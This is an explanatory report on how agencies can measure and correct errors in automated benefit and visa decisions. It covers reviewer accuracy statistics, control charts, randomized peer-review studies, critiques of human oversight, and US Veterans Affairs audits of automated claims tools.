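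Gibbs and colleagues tested their methods on safety checks of language models, coding of interview transcripts, and labelling of text and images, but not on decisions about benefits or visas. The share of errors that escaped was generally close to the target, though some versions overshot it slightly on two of the datasets. Their guarantee is weak when errors are rare, because it only limits the gap between the actual share and the target to (1/η + 1/γ) divided by the expected number of errors, where γ is the random share and η sets how far the threshold moves each time. With a 5% random share, 1/γ is 20, so that term alone allows a gap of 20 percentage points after 100 expected errors and one point after 2,000.

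When agencies launch a system, they also have to choose the threshold at which it may decide alone. *Principled Human-AI Collaboration in Agentic Workflows* (2026) describes how to do this with a pilot. Experts judge a sample of the answers that each candidate threshold would release, and the method picks the threshold that automates the most while meeting an error limit. An agency could, for example, limit errors to 5% of released decisions and accept a 10% risk that the chosen threshold exceeds that limit. This guarantee covers only the process and the kind of cases in the pilot. It would not have covered HMRC's 2025 rollout of travel-data checks, which dropped a step that the pilot had included.

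### When reviewers make mistakes

Gibbs and colleagues assume that the auditor is always right, as do all the calculations above. Real reviewers miss some errors and object to some correct decisions. Two numbers describe how well they do. Sensitivity is the share of wrong decisions that they mark as wrong, and specificity is the share of correct decisions that they leave alone. Epidemiologists use the same terms for medical tests, and the formula in *A tutorial in estimating the prevalence of disease in humans and animals* also works for wrong decisions:

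observed rate = p × sensitivity + (1 − p) × (1 − specificity)

Suppose 200 of 10,000 decisions (2%) are wrong, and reviewers check them all with a sensitivity of 60% and a specificity of 98%. The reviewers catch 120 of the wrong decisions and miss 80. They also wrongly flag 196 of the 9,800 correct decisions (2%). They therefore report 316 errors, an error rate of about 3.2%, and about 62% of their flags are wrong. A developer who investigates these reports will spend most of that time on correct decisions.

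Reviewers can also understate the error rate. If the true rate were 10%, the same reviewers would report 7.8%. A fivefold increase in the true rate, from 2% to 10%, would therefore look like an increase of about two and a half times.

If the agency knows how accurate its reviewers are, it can work backwards to the true rate with a formula that Rogan and Gladen published in 1978:

corrected rate = (observed rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

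In the example, (0.0316 + 0.98 − 1) / (0.60 + 0.98 − 1) is 0.02, the 2% we started with. *The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification* (Edwards, Zivich and colleagues, 2026) applies the correction to a survey in East Africa in which 12 of 225 pregnant women tested positive for HIV. The correction lowers the observed rate from 5.3% to 2.4%. But the estimate of the test's specificity came from only 32 people without HIV, and the standard error of the corrected rate is 3.7 percentage points, larger than the rate itself.

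An agency would have the same difficulty. Suppose it reviews 400 decisions and has tested its reviewers on 50 decisions known to be wrong and 100 known to be right. Under the variance formula that Edwards and colleagues give, the margin of error around the corrected 2% is about 5.5 percentage points. Most of this uncertainty comes from the 100 correct decisions. When nearly all decisions are correct, a small mistake in estimating how often reviewers object to correct ones has a large effect on the corrected rate. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) proposes a way to divide the test cases between wrong and right decisions that reduces the margin of error.

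The correction can also give impossible answers. In *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026), the specificity of an automated checker on one set of films was estimated from three examples, and three of the four corrected rates were below zero. The correction also doesn't help when a checker finds no defects. *Catching One in Five* (2026) describes a language model that found none in a batch of transactions in which people had confirmed 23. Recidiviz reduces the risk of missed defects by having people read some of the notes that its automated checker rates as good.

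### Measuring the reviewers first

To measure sensitivity and specificity, an agency needs cases with a known right answer. If officers disagree on the right answer, the measurement is unreliable. For example, if two officers separately decide the same files and disagree on 10% of them, a system that decided exactly as one officer does would also disagree with the other on 10%. An agency that had never compared its officers might mistake that 10% for the system's error rate.

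Raw agreement can overstate consistency when most applications succeed. Two officers who each approved 95% of files at random, without reading them, would agree 90.5% of the time, so agreement of 92% would be barely better than chance. Statisticians often correct for this with Cohen's kappa, which divides the agreement beyond chance by the maximum possible agreement beyond chance. Here kappa is 1.5 points divided by 9.5, or about 0.16, where 1 would be perfect agreement. The rate at which IRCC's officers agree with a tool on routine applications can mislead in the same way, because the officers would probably approve almost all of those applications anyway.

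*Right Diagnosis, Unsafe Route* (2026), an audit of medical AI, includes a simple way to measure agreement among reviewers. Ten clinicians rated the same 50 errors before the main review, and the researchers kept these 500 ratings out of their final estimates. An agency could give ten officers the same 50 files. If the officers split evenly on some files, the agency should clarify the policy or refer those files to a senior officer before it counts anything as a system error.

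*Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026), a paper on software testing, recommends that reviewers write down their own judgement before they see the machine's. It also recommends planting known faults among the work they check and recording how many they catch. In a benefits office, a manager could add files with an altered income figure. But the catch rate may be too optimistic, because managers can only plant the kinds of error they have thought of, and reviewers who catch every altered figure may still miss the late January wages.

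### Faults that remain at any sample size

GAO explains the difference between precision and accuracy with a bathroom scale. Weighing 400 men instead of 100 halves the margin of error around their average weight, from about 6.7 pounds to 3.3. But if the scale is one pound off, the average stays one pound off, even if the auditors weigh everyone. Sample review can have this kind of problem in several ways.

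The agency may draw its sample from the wrong cases. DWP selects from claims in payment, so its sample excludes people it wrongly refused. IRCC's sample of automatic approvals has a similar gap. American unemployment insurance has sampled denials as well as payments since 2001, and the U.S. Department of Labor's *Unemployment Insurance Program Letter No. 01-26* (2025) instructs states to complete both samples. For denials, however, investigators check only the reason the state gave. If a state refused someone for leaving a job voluntarily, they don't examine whether it also miscalculated the person's earnings.

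Reviewers may also check a decision against the system's rule instead of the law, as they probably would have done with the unlawful cancellations of job seekers' payments in Australia. Reviewing 10,000 cancellations instead of 100 would then only have confirmed more times that the software followed its rule. A lawyer could have found the error without a sample by comparing that rule with the amended statute.

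Reviewing more files does not help if reviewers see only the incomplete records that the system used. American unemployment investigators reconstruct each claim using information they have verified, and can contact the claimant, employers and other parties. This takes far more work than reading a screen, and it still leaves gaps when investigators do not interview the claimant, since people denied a benefit often know which fact is missing. In its 2024 figures, the U.S. Department of Labor reports no claimant interview for 19% of sampled payments and 41% to 56% of sampled denials, depending on the type of denial.

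Some decisions have no agreed right answer. When a decision depends on whether a job seeker made "reasonable efforts", two competent officers may reach different conclusions, both of them lawful. A larger sample will show more precisely how often officers differ, but not which of them is right. The agency can still use the sample to check consistency, such as whether the system refuses people with two missed appointments more often than officers do. To call that difference an error rate, the agency would first have to decide what counts as reasonable, and a court might later disagree.

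### From one error to everyone affected

Reviewers who find one error in 300 files have a poor estimate of the error rate. But if the error comes from a written rule, that one file may be enough to find everyone it affected. After Ana's case, a developer could search the database for everyone with more than one monthly wage payment in the same month, recalculate their income and correct the refusals, without having to estimate how many there are.

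So reviewers should look for the cause of every error they find, even when the error rate is low. If they only record "one wrong, 299 right", the agency will conclude that the system works well and leave the rule in place.

Tracing an error is harder with a learned model. Suppose the fraud model gives an honest claimant a high score, and a developer who changes one input at a time finds that removing the second address lowers it. Because the model combines many inputs, a second address may change the score a lot in one file and hardly at all in another. Staff would have to review more files to learn whether there is a pattern. If the model had wrongly flagged 20 of 100 honest claimants with two addresses and 5 of 100 with one, the Wilson intervals would be about 13% to 29% and 2% to 11%. The intervals don't overlap, so the difference is probably real.

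Even then, the agency would only know that the model treats the group badly. Someone would still have to open the flagged files to see which flags were mistaken. Retraining the model might fix those cases and create errors elsewhere, so the agency would need a new sample afterwards. Where developers turn learned patterns into fixed if-then rules, as IRCC does, staff can list every application that a rule approved, but they still need a sample to find out how often the rule approves people who aren't eligible.

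### Repeated samples and drift

A single sample describes the system during the period it covers. To notice drift, an agency has to repeat the sample and distinguish a real change from ordinary variation. Factories have long used control charts for this. Staff plot the error rate from each sample and draw limits around the normal rate, usually at three standard errors:

limit = p ± 3 × √(p(1 − p) / n)

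If a system normally gets 2% of cases wrong and reviewers sample 200 a week, the chart's upper limit is just under 5%. The lower limit would be negative, so the chart stops at zero. Four errors in a week are normal, and seven or eight can easily happen by chance, but ten or more should start an investigation. If nothing has changed, this rule will give a false alarm about once every two and a half years.

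The chart is slow to show a moderate change. If the true error rate doubled to 4%, each weekly sample would have about a 28% chance of crossing the limit, so the agency would wait between three and four weeks on average for a signal. If it cut its reviews to one sample of 200 a month after a run of good results, the average wait would be more than three months. Larger samples shorten the wait, as does adding a rule that counts several high results in a row as a signal.

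Reviewers' mistakes make drift harder to see. If reviewers catch 60% of wrong decisions and wrongly flag 2% of correct ones, they would report an increase in the error rate from 2% to 4% as one from 3.2% to 4.3%. A change of reviewers or of the checklist can also change the reported rate when the system hasn't changed, so staff should mark such changes on the chart. They can also chart each stratum separately, because a sharp rise among delivery drivers may barely affect the overall rate.

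If reviewers keep applying the old wording after the law changes, the change may not appear on the chart at all. Someone has to be responsible for updating the reviewers' instructions on the day the law changes.

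## Experiments on review and feedback

A control chart can show that an error rate has changed, but not whether review improved the decisions. To find out, an agency has to compare cases that went through review with similar cases that didn't. The comparison is most reliable when the agency picks the cases or officers at random, because the two groups then differ only by the review and by chance. Researchers have rarely run such experiments inside government. In the two strongest studies, people checked other people's decisions, and no software was involved.

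### Random review at the Board of Veterans' Appeals

American veterans who dispute a decision on their benefits can appeal to the Board of Veterans' Appeals. At the time of the study, about 90 human judges decided some 50,000 cases a year, most about disability compensation.

For nearly 15 years, the Board picked 5% to 10% of its judges' draft opinions at random and sent them to a team of full-time staff attorneys. If the team found a legal error, it wrote the judge a memorandum, and the judge could correct the draft before the Board issued it. The Board wanted to measure accuracy and reduce the number of decisions that failed on appeal.

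Ho, Handan-Nader and colleagues (2019), in *Quality review of mass adjudication*, treated this routine as a natural experiment because it already assigned cases to review by chance. They used the Board's internal records on nearly 600,000 cases to compare reviewed drafts with unreviewed ones. They measured whether the veteran appealed to the court above the Board, and whether the court reversed the decision or remanded it (sent it back for the Board to decide again). Review had no appreciable effect on either.

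Ho and colleagues describe their estimates as precise, and a rough calculation with invented rates shows why such a large caseload helps. Five percent of 600,000 is 30,000 reviewed cases. If the court sent back one decision in 20, chance alone would rarely produce a gap of more than 0.25 percentage points between the reviewed cases and the rest. If the attorneys faulted 6% of drafts, each of those had a 20% chance of being sent back, and a correction halved that chance, the share of reviewed decisions sent back would fall by 0.6 points. That is more than twice the 0.25-point margin, so even a modest benefit would probably have been detectable.

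Comparing reviewed with unreviewed decisions would not reveal a benefit that reached every case. If judges wrote all their opinions more carefully because any draft might be selected, both groups would improve. Both could also improve if a judge applied what they learned from one memorandum to later cases.

### Why the review made so little difference

The attorneys had to find errors and also produce the Board's accuracy rate. Ho and colleagues conclude from internal records that these tasks conflicted, because every error the attorneys marked made the Board look less accurate. The Stanford Institute for Economic Policy Research article *New research finds flaws in veterans' claims system* reports that the Board told Congress and the public for over a decade that 91% to 95% of its decisions were accurate. The Board's performance figures affected its funding. The researchers found that the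 Board counted errors in an extremely deferential way, so many weak decisions passed.

According to *Quality Assurance Systems in Agency Adjudication* (Ho, Marcus and Ray 2021), a draft report for a federal body that advises agencies on procedure, the Board said in 2002 that its reviewing attorneys looked for errors that would change the outcome on appeal. But when veterans appealed decisions that the attorneys had found free of error, the court remanded nearly three-quarters of them. The court would have remanded few of these decisions if the attorneys had judged drafts the same way it did.

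The share of all passed decisions that were wrong may be lower than three-quarters, because veterans tend to appeal the decisions they have a good chance of overturning. The court may also send a decision back because the Board explained it badly, and the veteran may still lose the second time. As a fairer test, Ho, Marcus and Ray suggest comparing decisions that reviewers passed with decisions that nobody reviewed. If the court sends back both kinds equally often, a reviewer's approval is no evidence that a decision is sound.

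The department's general counsel questioned the accuracy rate in 2010, long before the study, because the court was sending back so many decisions. In 2017, about 100 staff attorneys told congressional committees that they had lost confidence in the Board's management, citing higher production quotas and inadequate training. David Ames, who had run the review office and later co-wrote the study, called the accuracy rate "an essentially arbitrary number that glossed over quality problems". SIEPR's *When the VA misrepresents performance, veterans suffer* notes that the Board decided 52,661 cases in 2017 and 85,288 in 2018, a rise of 62%, and still reported 94% accuracy for 2018. The judges may have kept up their standards, but the measure was too lenient to give much evidence either way.

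GAO reported in 2023 that the Board's staff were still checking a random sample of drafts every month and tracking how the Board's decisions fared in court. But the Board had not fully assessed the causes of common errors, so it did not know how to prevent them.

The result applies only partly to ADM systems. Each memorandum corrected one draft, so even perfect reviewers would have left at least 90% of the Board's decisions unchanged. With software, one memorandum to a developer can lead to a fix that applies to every similar case. The Board's experience therefore doesn't show that sampling automated decisions is useless.

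The conflict of interest carries over more directly, because an agency that defends its software with an agreement rate also has a reason to want a high one. Reviewers could relax their standard without anyone changing the written instructions. Ho, Marcus and Ray recommend that agencies publish the exact criteria their reviewers use and consider releasing the reviewed decisions with names removed, so that outsiders can check the agreement rate.

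### Paired inspections in King County

The Board's attorneys reviewed drafts on their own and wrote to a judge only when they found a fault. The health department for Seattle and King County, Washington, tried a form of peer review that relied on discussion. In peer review, people who do the same job evaluate each other's work. Ho (2017), in *Does Peer Review Work?*, ran a randomized trial of the method with the department's food safety inspectors, who cover about 11,000 restaurants and other food businesses.

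The researchers randomly assigned half the inspectors to peer review for 16 weeks, while the other half worked as before. One day a week, each inspector in the peer review group visited businesses with a randomly chosen colleague. According to Public Health Insider's *Two heads are better than one* (2016), an article from the county's health department, they took turns leading the inspection, and each filled out a separate form. They then compared their forms and discussed the differences. The whole group also met weekly, and the county used the disagreements to write clearer standards and train staff on the violations that caused the most confusion.

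*Making Street-Level Bureaucracy Work* (Ho and Elias 2019) reports that inspectors cited major health code items differently in 60% of joint inspections, even when they saw identical conditions and agreed on the risks. In one Seattle restaurant, two inspectors disagreed about whether Caesar dressing made with raw eggs was a violation.

The researchers measured the program's effect on inspections that staff carried out alone. Peer review increased the number of violations detected by 17% to 19% and made inspectors more consistent with one another. Most of the increase came from inspectors who had been reluctant to cite violations, which narrowed the gap between lenient and strict colleagues. Ho and Elias don't give a confidence interval for the increase. The trial covered the staff of a single department, so another agency could see a noticeably larger or smaller effect.

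More citations don't necessarily mean more accurate inspections. If the lenient inspectors had been overlooking real hazards, citing more violations was an improvement. But some inspectors may have adopted their stricter colleagues' mistakes, and nobody had a list of the true violations in each kitchen to check against. Ho, Marcus and Ray warn that a group of officials can settle on a wrong reading of policy and approve each other's errors, as Australian staff might have done with the unlawful cancellations.

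The trial also can't show which part of the program worked, because the peer review group got the joint visits, the weekly meetings and the extra training together. The inspectors' comments suggest the visits mattered. One inspector told Ho that the group had thought it knew the code at first, and that comparing assessments was a "wake-up call". Others learned from a colleague with 18 years' experience who always asked deli managers to take their meat slicers apart. A year earlier, a slicer that was clean outside but dirty inside had contributed to a salmonella outbreak.

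Staff had worried that reviewing one another would cause friction, but the program was popular, and the county extended it to all its food inspectors. They now do joint inspections every month or two. But substantial differences between inspectors remained.

When the county later introduced public ratings for restaurants, it phased them in so that researchers could measure their effects. Independent contractors also checked kitchens for risky practices but did not report to the owners. In the early results, inspectors cited fewer critical violations under the rating system, but the contractors found no appreciable change in risky practices. Ho and Elias infer that the ratings made inspectors more lenient. The Board's reviewers had also been lenient when their findings counted toward a published figure. An agency that publishes accuracy rates for its ADM systems may need a second group of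 reviewers who have no stake in the result to recheck some of the files.

An agency could adapt the joint inspections by having two officers decide the same application separately, then compare their answers before seeing the system's decision. If they agree with each other but not with the system, they can send the developer a well-supported report.

### Giving officials an answer

The US Social Security Administration (SSA) has a procedure for replying to officials who object. Its judges decide disability claims, and its Appeals Council can send those decisions back. By the early 2000s, the agency had learned that sending decisions back changed little, because the Council kept doing so for much the same reasons. Ho, Marcus and Ray, one of whom helped run SSA's appeals operation, describe the agency's response.

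The Appeals Council mapped the issues that a judge must consider in 2,000 types of decision and listed 156 specific errors, each with its own code. Staff could then see which errors clustered in one office and which occurred everywhere. Ambiguous policy caused some persistent errors, so the agency clarified the policy instead of correcting judges one at a time.

SSA also lets judges object when they think the Appeals Council was wrong to send a case back. The Council member responsible must analyse the objection and respond. If the judge and the member still disagree, two managers from each side discuss the case and give both of them feedback. A successful objection improves the judge's quality statistics, which gives judges an incentive to object. The Council also discusses the results at its meetings.

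This is almost a complete staff feedback loop, but the judges' objections go to other decision-makers instead of developers. No randomized comparison shows how much it improves decisions. SSA also has a program called Insight, which checks draft decisions for over 30 possible problems, such as a citation to a regulation that doesn't exist. The agency found fewer errors after adopting it, but without a rigorous evaluation it can't rule out other causes, such as new training.

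### When officials see a score

*A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) studied hotline workers in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, who decide whether the county should investigate reports of possible child abuse or neglect. A statistical model gives the workers a risk score for the family. A technical fault caused errors in some of the model's inputs, so workers sometimes saw a miscalculated score.

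The researchers recalculated the scores and compared them with the scores the workers had seen and the decisions they had made. Workers were less likely to follow the tool's recommendation when the score on the screen was wrong, even when they needed a supervisor's approval to override it, so they evidently weren't just copying the score.

Call workers had other information, including what the caller told them. A reviewer who sees only the data that produced a wrong score would find it harder to notice the fault. The wrong scores also weren't assigned at random, so the affected calls may have differed from the others in ways that influenced the workers. And the recalculated score is only the estimate the model should have produced, so a worker who departed from a faulty score may still have made the wrong decision about the child.

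The overrides protected some families from the fault but did not fix it. Data on the workers' decisions can't show whether the workers told anyone that the scores looked odd.

Alon-Barkat and Busuioc (2023), in *Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making*, tested for automation bias in three experiments in the Netherlands, the last with civil servants. Participants read a hypothetical case and received a prediction attributed to either an algorithm or a human expert. If people trust software too readily, they should follow the algorithm more often than the expert, but the researchers did not find this in any of the experiments.

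The result is reassuring only in that participants didn't give advice extra weight for coming from an algorithm. They may still have accepted both kinds of advice with too little scrutiny. If a reviewer ticks "yes" beside Ana's wrongly calculated income, the harm is the same whether the reviewer trusts computers in particular or official figures in general. An experiment with a hypothetical case also can't reproduce the conditions of an officer in the tenth hour of reviewing similar files.

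Alon-Barkat and Busuioc also looked for selective adherence, a tendency to follow advice about a person more often when it matches a stereotype of that person's group. They found it in their second experiment, with both human and algorithmic advice, but not among the civil servants. The civil servants took part soon after a scandal in which Dutch authorities relied on a discriminatory algorithm and wrongly pursued families over childcare benefits. The researchers suggest the scandal made officials more alert to discrimination. If so, that alertness could fade, and an agency would have to repeat the test to find out whether it had.

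### Testing blind review directly

These studies don't directly compare blind re-decision with checklist review, but an agency that already reviews a sample could do so at little extra cost by planting known errors in some files and randomly assigning each file to one of the two methods. Suppose each group receives 100 files with planted errors. If the checklist reviewers catch 60 and the blind reviewers catch 80, the difference is 20 percentage points, with a margin of error of about 12. Blind review would then be better at finding errors of that kind.

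The agency should also include correct decisions in the test, since blind reviewers may disagree with those more often too. It should record how long each method takes. If a blind re-decision takes four times as long as a checklist, an agency with a fixed number of hours would catch more errors with the checklist, even if checklist reviewers catch only 60% of the errors in the cases they review. But they may consistently overlook errors in figures the system has already calculated, so the agency should compare the two methods for each type of error.

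Some of the planted errors should appear only in outside evidence, as Ana's did in her payslips, so that the agency learns whether either method can catch them.

### Green's argument against relying on human oversight

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, Green (2022) argues that governments have overestimated officials' ability to correct software. He examined 41 documents from around the world, including laws, official guidance and manuals for particular tools. Twenty of them, all enacted or proposed laws, restrict decisions made "solely" by automated means. The best known is the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation, which gives people a qualified right not to be subject to such decisions when the effects are significant.

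He sees two flaws in these policies. First, most research suggests people can't reliably do what the policies require. Second, if officials can't catch a tool's errors, their presence makes a faulty tool look safe without making it any safer. Agencies and vendors can then blame the official who approved a bad decision instead of taking responsibility for the tool.

The Allegheny study counts against a strong version of the first claim, since call workers noticed something wrong in at least some cases. The Dutch experiments count against the idea that civil servants automatically defer to algorithms. But Green says that people can't oversee algorithms reliably, and neither study shows that they can. Workers who follow wrong scores less often than right ones will still follow some wrong ones. The King County inspectors often disagreed even without a computer to influence them, so it is hard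 to treat a single official's approval as proof that a decision is right.

The Board's program supports the second claim, although it involved no algorithm. Its reviewers changed little, but their findings let the Board tell Congress that more than nine in ten decisions were accurate. An agency could use a sample review of automated decisions in the same way if its reviewers were lenient and its summary left out how they had counted errors.

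Green's criticism doesn't apply equally to both quality controls, however. He defines human oversight as a person's judgement at the moment an algorithm makes a particular prediction or decision. This includes an officer approving or overriding a result, but not a later review of sampled decisions or a report to the developer. An honest sample review could even support his argument by measuring how many of the tool's errors officers fail to catch.

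Green proposes that agencies rely on what he calls institutional oversight rather than on individual officials. Before adopting an algorithm for high-stakes decisions, an agency would have to justify in writing why the algorithm suits the task and provide evidence that any human oversight it plans will work. The agency would then publish its justification, and could start using the algorithm only after public review and democratic approval. It should not use an algorithm that is untrustworthy or violates fundamental rights, even with human oversight.

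Agencies can realistically meet the demand for evidence. King County tested its program in four months with its existing staff, and the Board could have evaluated its own at any time, because it was already selecting cases at random. Green's rule would require IRCC to test whether officers who don't know a model's rules check applications more carefully.

None of these experiments tested public approval, so it is harder to assess. The Board published its accuracy rate for years, but publication alone did not correct the rate. Outside researchers, one of whom had headed the review office, exposed the problem once they had case-level data and internal records. Citizens asked to approve a benefits algorithm would need similar access, or the help of someone independent who had it.

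Approval before launch also can't account for later changes. HMRC dropped a check after its pilot, and Australia's Parliament changed the law on job seekers' payments while the software stayed the same. An agency could have honestly justified either system before launch and still harmed people later. To prevent this, an approval would have to expire whenever the law or the process changes.

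## Audits of automated claims at the US Department of Veterans Affairs

Auditors from the inspector general's office at the US Department of Veterans Affairs (VA) have re-examined automated claims that the agency's internal reviewers had also checked. They found many errors that the internal reviews had missed or had not counted. The inspector general's office is independent and doesn't report to the officials who run the claims system.

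The audits concern different kinds of software, and findings about one don't apply to another. In December 2021, the Veterans Benefits Administration (VBA), the part of VA that handles claims, introduced a tool called Automated Decision Support. It gathers medical records and summarizes the evidence, but a human rater decides the claim. Another system, pension automation, processes some claims from bereaved families from start to finish, including making the decision and writing the decision letter. Raters complete disability decisions in a third program, VBMS-R, which suggests ratings and displays warnings that they can override.

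### Hypertension claims

VBA first tried the evidence tool on claims from veterans who already had a rating for hypertension (high blood pressure) and wanted a higher one. Ratings run from 0 to 100% and determine the monthly payment. The tool searched a veteran's records for blood pressure readings and medication and listed them on a summary sheet. A note on the sheet warned raters that the tool did not search every source and that they had to check the rest themselves.

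Auditors from the VA Office of Inspector General reviewed two random samples of 30 claims each from the 183 that the Veterans Benefits Administration (VBA) completed using automation between December 2021 and September 2022 (*Improvements Needed for VBA's Claims Automation Project*, 2023). They judged 16 of the 60 decisions (27%) to be wrong. The 95% Wilson interval is about 17% to 39%, but the true uncertainty is somewhat smaller because the samples covered about a third of all the claims.

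The auditors found that the summary sheets were worse, with missing, duplicate or incorrect evidence on 28 of the 60. One sheet gave a reading from 1 January 1902 for a veteran born in 1959, and listed several oxygen levels as blood pressure. Another omitted one of three readings taken on the same day. The rater apparently relied on the two listed readings, one of which was high enough for an increase, and raised the rating. With all three readings, the evidence didn't support an increase.

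VA OIG blamed most of the wrong decisions on confusing guidance. The rating depends on the veteran's "predominant" blood pressure. VBA's manual requires three readings at a disability exam, but in December 2021 a leader of VBA's automation office told staff in Boise, Idaho, where the project began, that one reading could be enough if it fitted the other evidence and did not come from a period of distress. Raters told the auditors they would decide an automated claim differently from an ordinary one.

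VBA's quality reviewers also disagreed about whether one reading was enough. One marked a decision as wrong because it used a single reading, while another passed a similar decision. VBA's offices settled on three readings in January 2023. National reviewers then checked 35 automated claims that raters had decided based on one reading, and found that 27 needed correction.

VA's lawyers had advised a month earlier that the law doesn't forbid relying on one reading. VA's health service said in a medical opinion that one reading would not be enough. Some of the 16 errors therefore violated VBA's policy but perhaps not the law. VBA agreed with the auditors' error findings, but it could have settled the standard before the project processed any veterans' claims.

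### How the internal review reached 100%

VBA had started its own review of the summary sheets in June 2022. Local quality reviewers checked 167 of the 183 claims (91%), including most of those in the auditors' first sample, and the automation office reported that the sheets were 100% accurate. The review covered too many of the claims for sampling error to explain why its result differed from the auditors'.

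When the auditors showed the automation office's leaders what they had found, the leaders couldn't explain why the internal review had missed it. One suggested that local quality reviewers were not the best people for the job because they had no expertise in automation.

VBA gave a different explanation in its formal comments on the audit. It said the reviewers had found deficiencies and referred them to the automation office, which checked only whether the automation logic was technically faulty, decided that it wasn't, and reported 100% accuracy. VBA objected to the remark about expertise because it implied that field staff had done poor work. The auditors kept the remark, saying it reflected their interviews.

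Each explanation calls for a different remedy. If the reviewers lacked expertise, VBA could train them or hire specialists, and it did bring in a contractor. If VBA's later account is right, better reviewers would not have changed the score. A tool that can't search a particular database will leave out the readings stored there even if its logic is sound, and the rater still won't get them. VBA's account also describes a failure of staff feedback, since officers' observations reached the developers but were then missing from the results.

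The automation office had reasons to doubt the 100% score. Its documents recorded problems with the sheets' accuracy as early as January 2022, and managers knew the tool couldn't search all the data sources. According to VA OIG, the office's leaders nevertheless did not question or validate the score. They could have checked it by comparing a few sheets with the veterans' files.

By January 2023, the contractor had examined 37 summary sheets and found errors on every one. Three groups had now reviewed such sheets and reported that 0%, 47% and 100% were deficient. The contractor may have looked at different sheets from the auditors or counted smaller faults.

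The internal review covered only the tool's work, such as the sheets and requests for medical exams. VBA relied on its ordinary quality programs, which draw random samples from all claims, to check the raters' decisions. Those programs had reviewed only three of the 183 automated claims and found no errors, which is weak evidence about the rest. VBA's head of quality sampling told the auditors that the programs weren't designed to give valid results for a single disability.

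### Did the sheets cause the wrong decisions?

The auditors recommended that VBA monitor the accuracy of both the sheets and the final decisions. VBA agreed only in part, arguing that there was "no direct link (or causation)" between the tool and the accuracy of decisions, because raters must read the whole file and use their own judgement. It also cited early figures from its local quality reviews, in which raters were right in 97% of hypertension claims with the tool and about 95% of claims without it.

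Raters can correct a bad sheet, but some told the auditors that, despite the warning, there was a risk of deciding a claim from the sheet alone, which would be automation bias. The claims behind VBA's two percentages may also have differed in other ways, because only selected offices had the tool.

A better test would compare the error rates of claims with deficient sheets and claims with sound ones. VA OIG doesn't report how many of the 16 wrong decisions had one of the 28 deficient sheets, so its figures can't settle the question either.

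VBA also complained that the auditors had no technologist on their team and had judged an early prototype from a newly formed office. The auditors replied that they were assessing whether the product supported accurate decisions, not the technology behind it. Their answer is persuasive because VBA was using the prototype on real claims. VBA can fairly say, though, that results from 183 early claims don't describe the tool it uses now.

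VBA's reply describes a more complete process for staff feedback than before. Staff at pilot offices can record problems in feedback trackers, which the automation office monitors and passes on to the supplier. They can also raise problems at monthly meetings, where VBA says it resolves what it can immediately. In April 2023, it asked 142 users for their views on hypertension claims and received 78 responses. VBA also listed changes to the tool, such as removing duplicate records, but it attributed them to the auditors' findings and didn't identify any that began with a particular officer's report.

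### Survivors' claims

When a veteran dies of an illness or injury connected to military service, the veteran's spouse, children or parents may receive a monthly payment. Pension automation reads the application and death certificate, applies written rules, and can grant the claim without staff review. If the rules don't allow a grant, the claim goes to VBA staff, so the system doesn't deny these claims by itself.

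VA OIG's *Review of Automated Decisions for Veterans' Service-Connected Death Claims* (2026) covers about 8,100 automated grants from September 2023 through August 2024. The auditors reviewed 160 of them, half for deaths related to hypertension, because early tests had suggested a higher risk of error in those grants. They weighted the results to represent all the grants.

The evidence supported most of the grants. But the auditors found legal or procedural deficiencies in the decisions or letters for all 160 claims, and estimated that at least 8,000 of the 8,100 claims had at least one. The decisions typically listed the death certificate as evidence but left out other documents, such as proof of marriage. In 145 cases, the letter didn't state the findings in the claimant's favour. Those findings matter even after a claim succeeds, because later officials must generally accept them. For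 example, a widow can cite a letter recording that VBA accepted her marriage if an official questions the marriage years later.

Some deficiencies were less serious. In 134 cases, an internal summary listed information in the wrong order. In 159, the decision used a short explanation when VBA's manual required a long one. Staff who decided claims by hand also often used short explanations, and VA dropped the requirement in March 2025, the month the auditors presented their findings. The finding that nearly all decisions were deficient is therefore a poor measure of how many families the system harmed.

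Nine of the 160 grants led to wrong payments. In some, the system linked the death to military service without medical evidence or didn't verify that the claimant was eligible. According to Task & Purpose, one family whose relative had died of heart disease was wrongly approved for $22,692 within two days. Other errors underpaid survivors because the system didn't add an allowance for a spouse who needed a caregiver.

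VA OIG reports that at least 2% of grants had such an error, leading to at least $2.7 million in improper payments. Both figures are the lower ends of its estimates. The central estimates are 418 grants, or about 5%, and $6.7 million. The uncertainty is large because the sample contained only nine errors, and the 90% interval runs from 124 to 713 grants.

### Two checklists

VBA's pension service had a checklist for reviewing claims that staff decided and another for claims that the system decided. VA OIG's description allows this comparison:

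| Does the reviewer check... | Claims decided by staff | Claims decided by the system |
|---|---|---|
| whether the summary of evidence is complete? | Yes | No |
| whether someone developed and researched the claim properly? | Yes | No |
| the explanation of the decision? | Yes | No |
| whether the letter contains everything the law requires? | Yes | No |
| whether the decision to grant was right? | Yes | Yes, mainly by looking for automation defects |
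| whether the system extracted the data correctly? | Doesn't apply | Yes |
| whether the system followed its automation requirements? | Doesn't apply | Yes |

The checklist for automated claims also left out the type of evidence, the form numbers and the date VBA received each document, all of which VBA's manual requires.

Suppose the software's written requirements call for a general description of the law in every letter instead of the findings about that claimant. A reviewer using the automation checklist would pass every letter for which the system read the death certificate correctly, followed its requirements and granted a valid claim, but a reviewer who compared the letters with the statute would fail the first one. The automation checklist can find cases in which the software departs from its requirements, but not errors in the requirements themselves.

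VBA agreed to revise the automation checklist but said it should never be identical to the one for manually processed claims. It argued that reviewers of manual claims look for "human variance", which doesn't exist in software that follows fixed requirements. The auditors replied that they only wanted a checklist reviewers could use to identify decisions and letters that break the law or the manual, not an identical one.

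VBA's argument is partly right, because reviewers gain little by checking the same legal wording hundreds of times if every letter comes from one template. VBA could have had a lawyer check the template and left the sample reviewers to look for misread documents and unusual family situations.

An analyst at VBA had reported the missing evidence in April 2020, through the system staff use to log defects. The pension service closed the report the same month without changing anything. It reasoned that the letter would list the application and the decision would list the death certificate, which together would satisfy the law. The auditors disagreed, partly because the letters used vague descriptions such as "The application", with no form number or date.

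This dispute was about what the law required, and the service that rejected the report had also created the automation rules. Disagreements like this need to go to someone other than the creator of the rules, as they can at the Social Security Administration.

VBA also maintained that its automated decisions "comply with all legal requirements", noting that the law sets no minimum number of favorable findings and lets VBA put them in either the decision or the letter. The option to use the letter does not answer the auditors' criticism, because they found that the letters typically referred survivors to a general attachment and did not list the actual findings.

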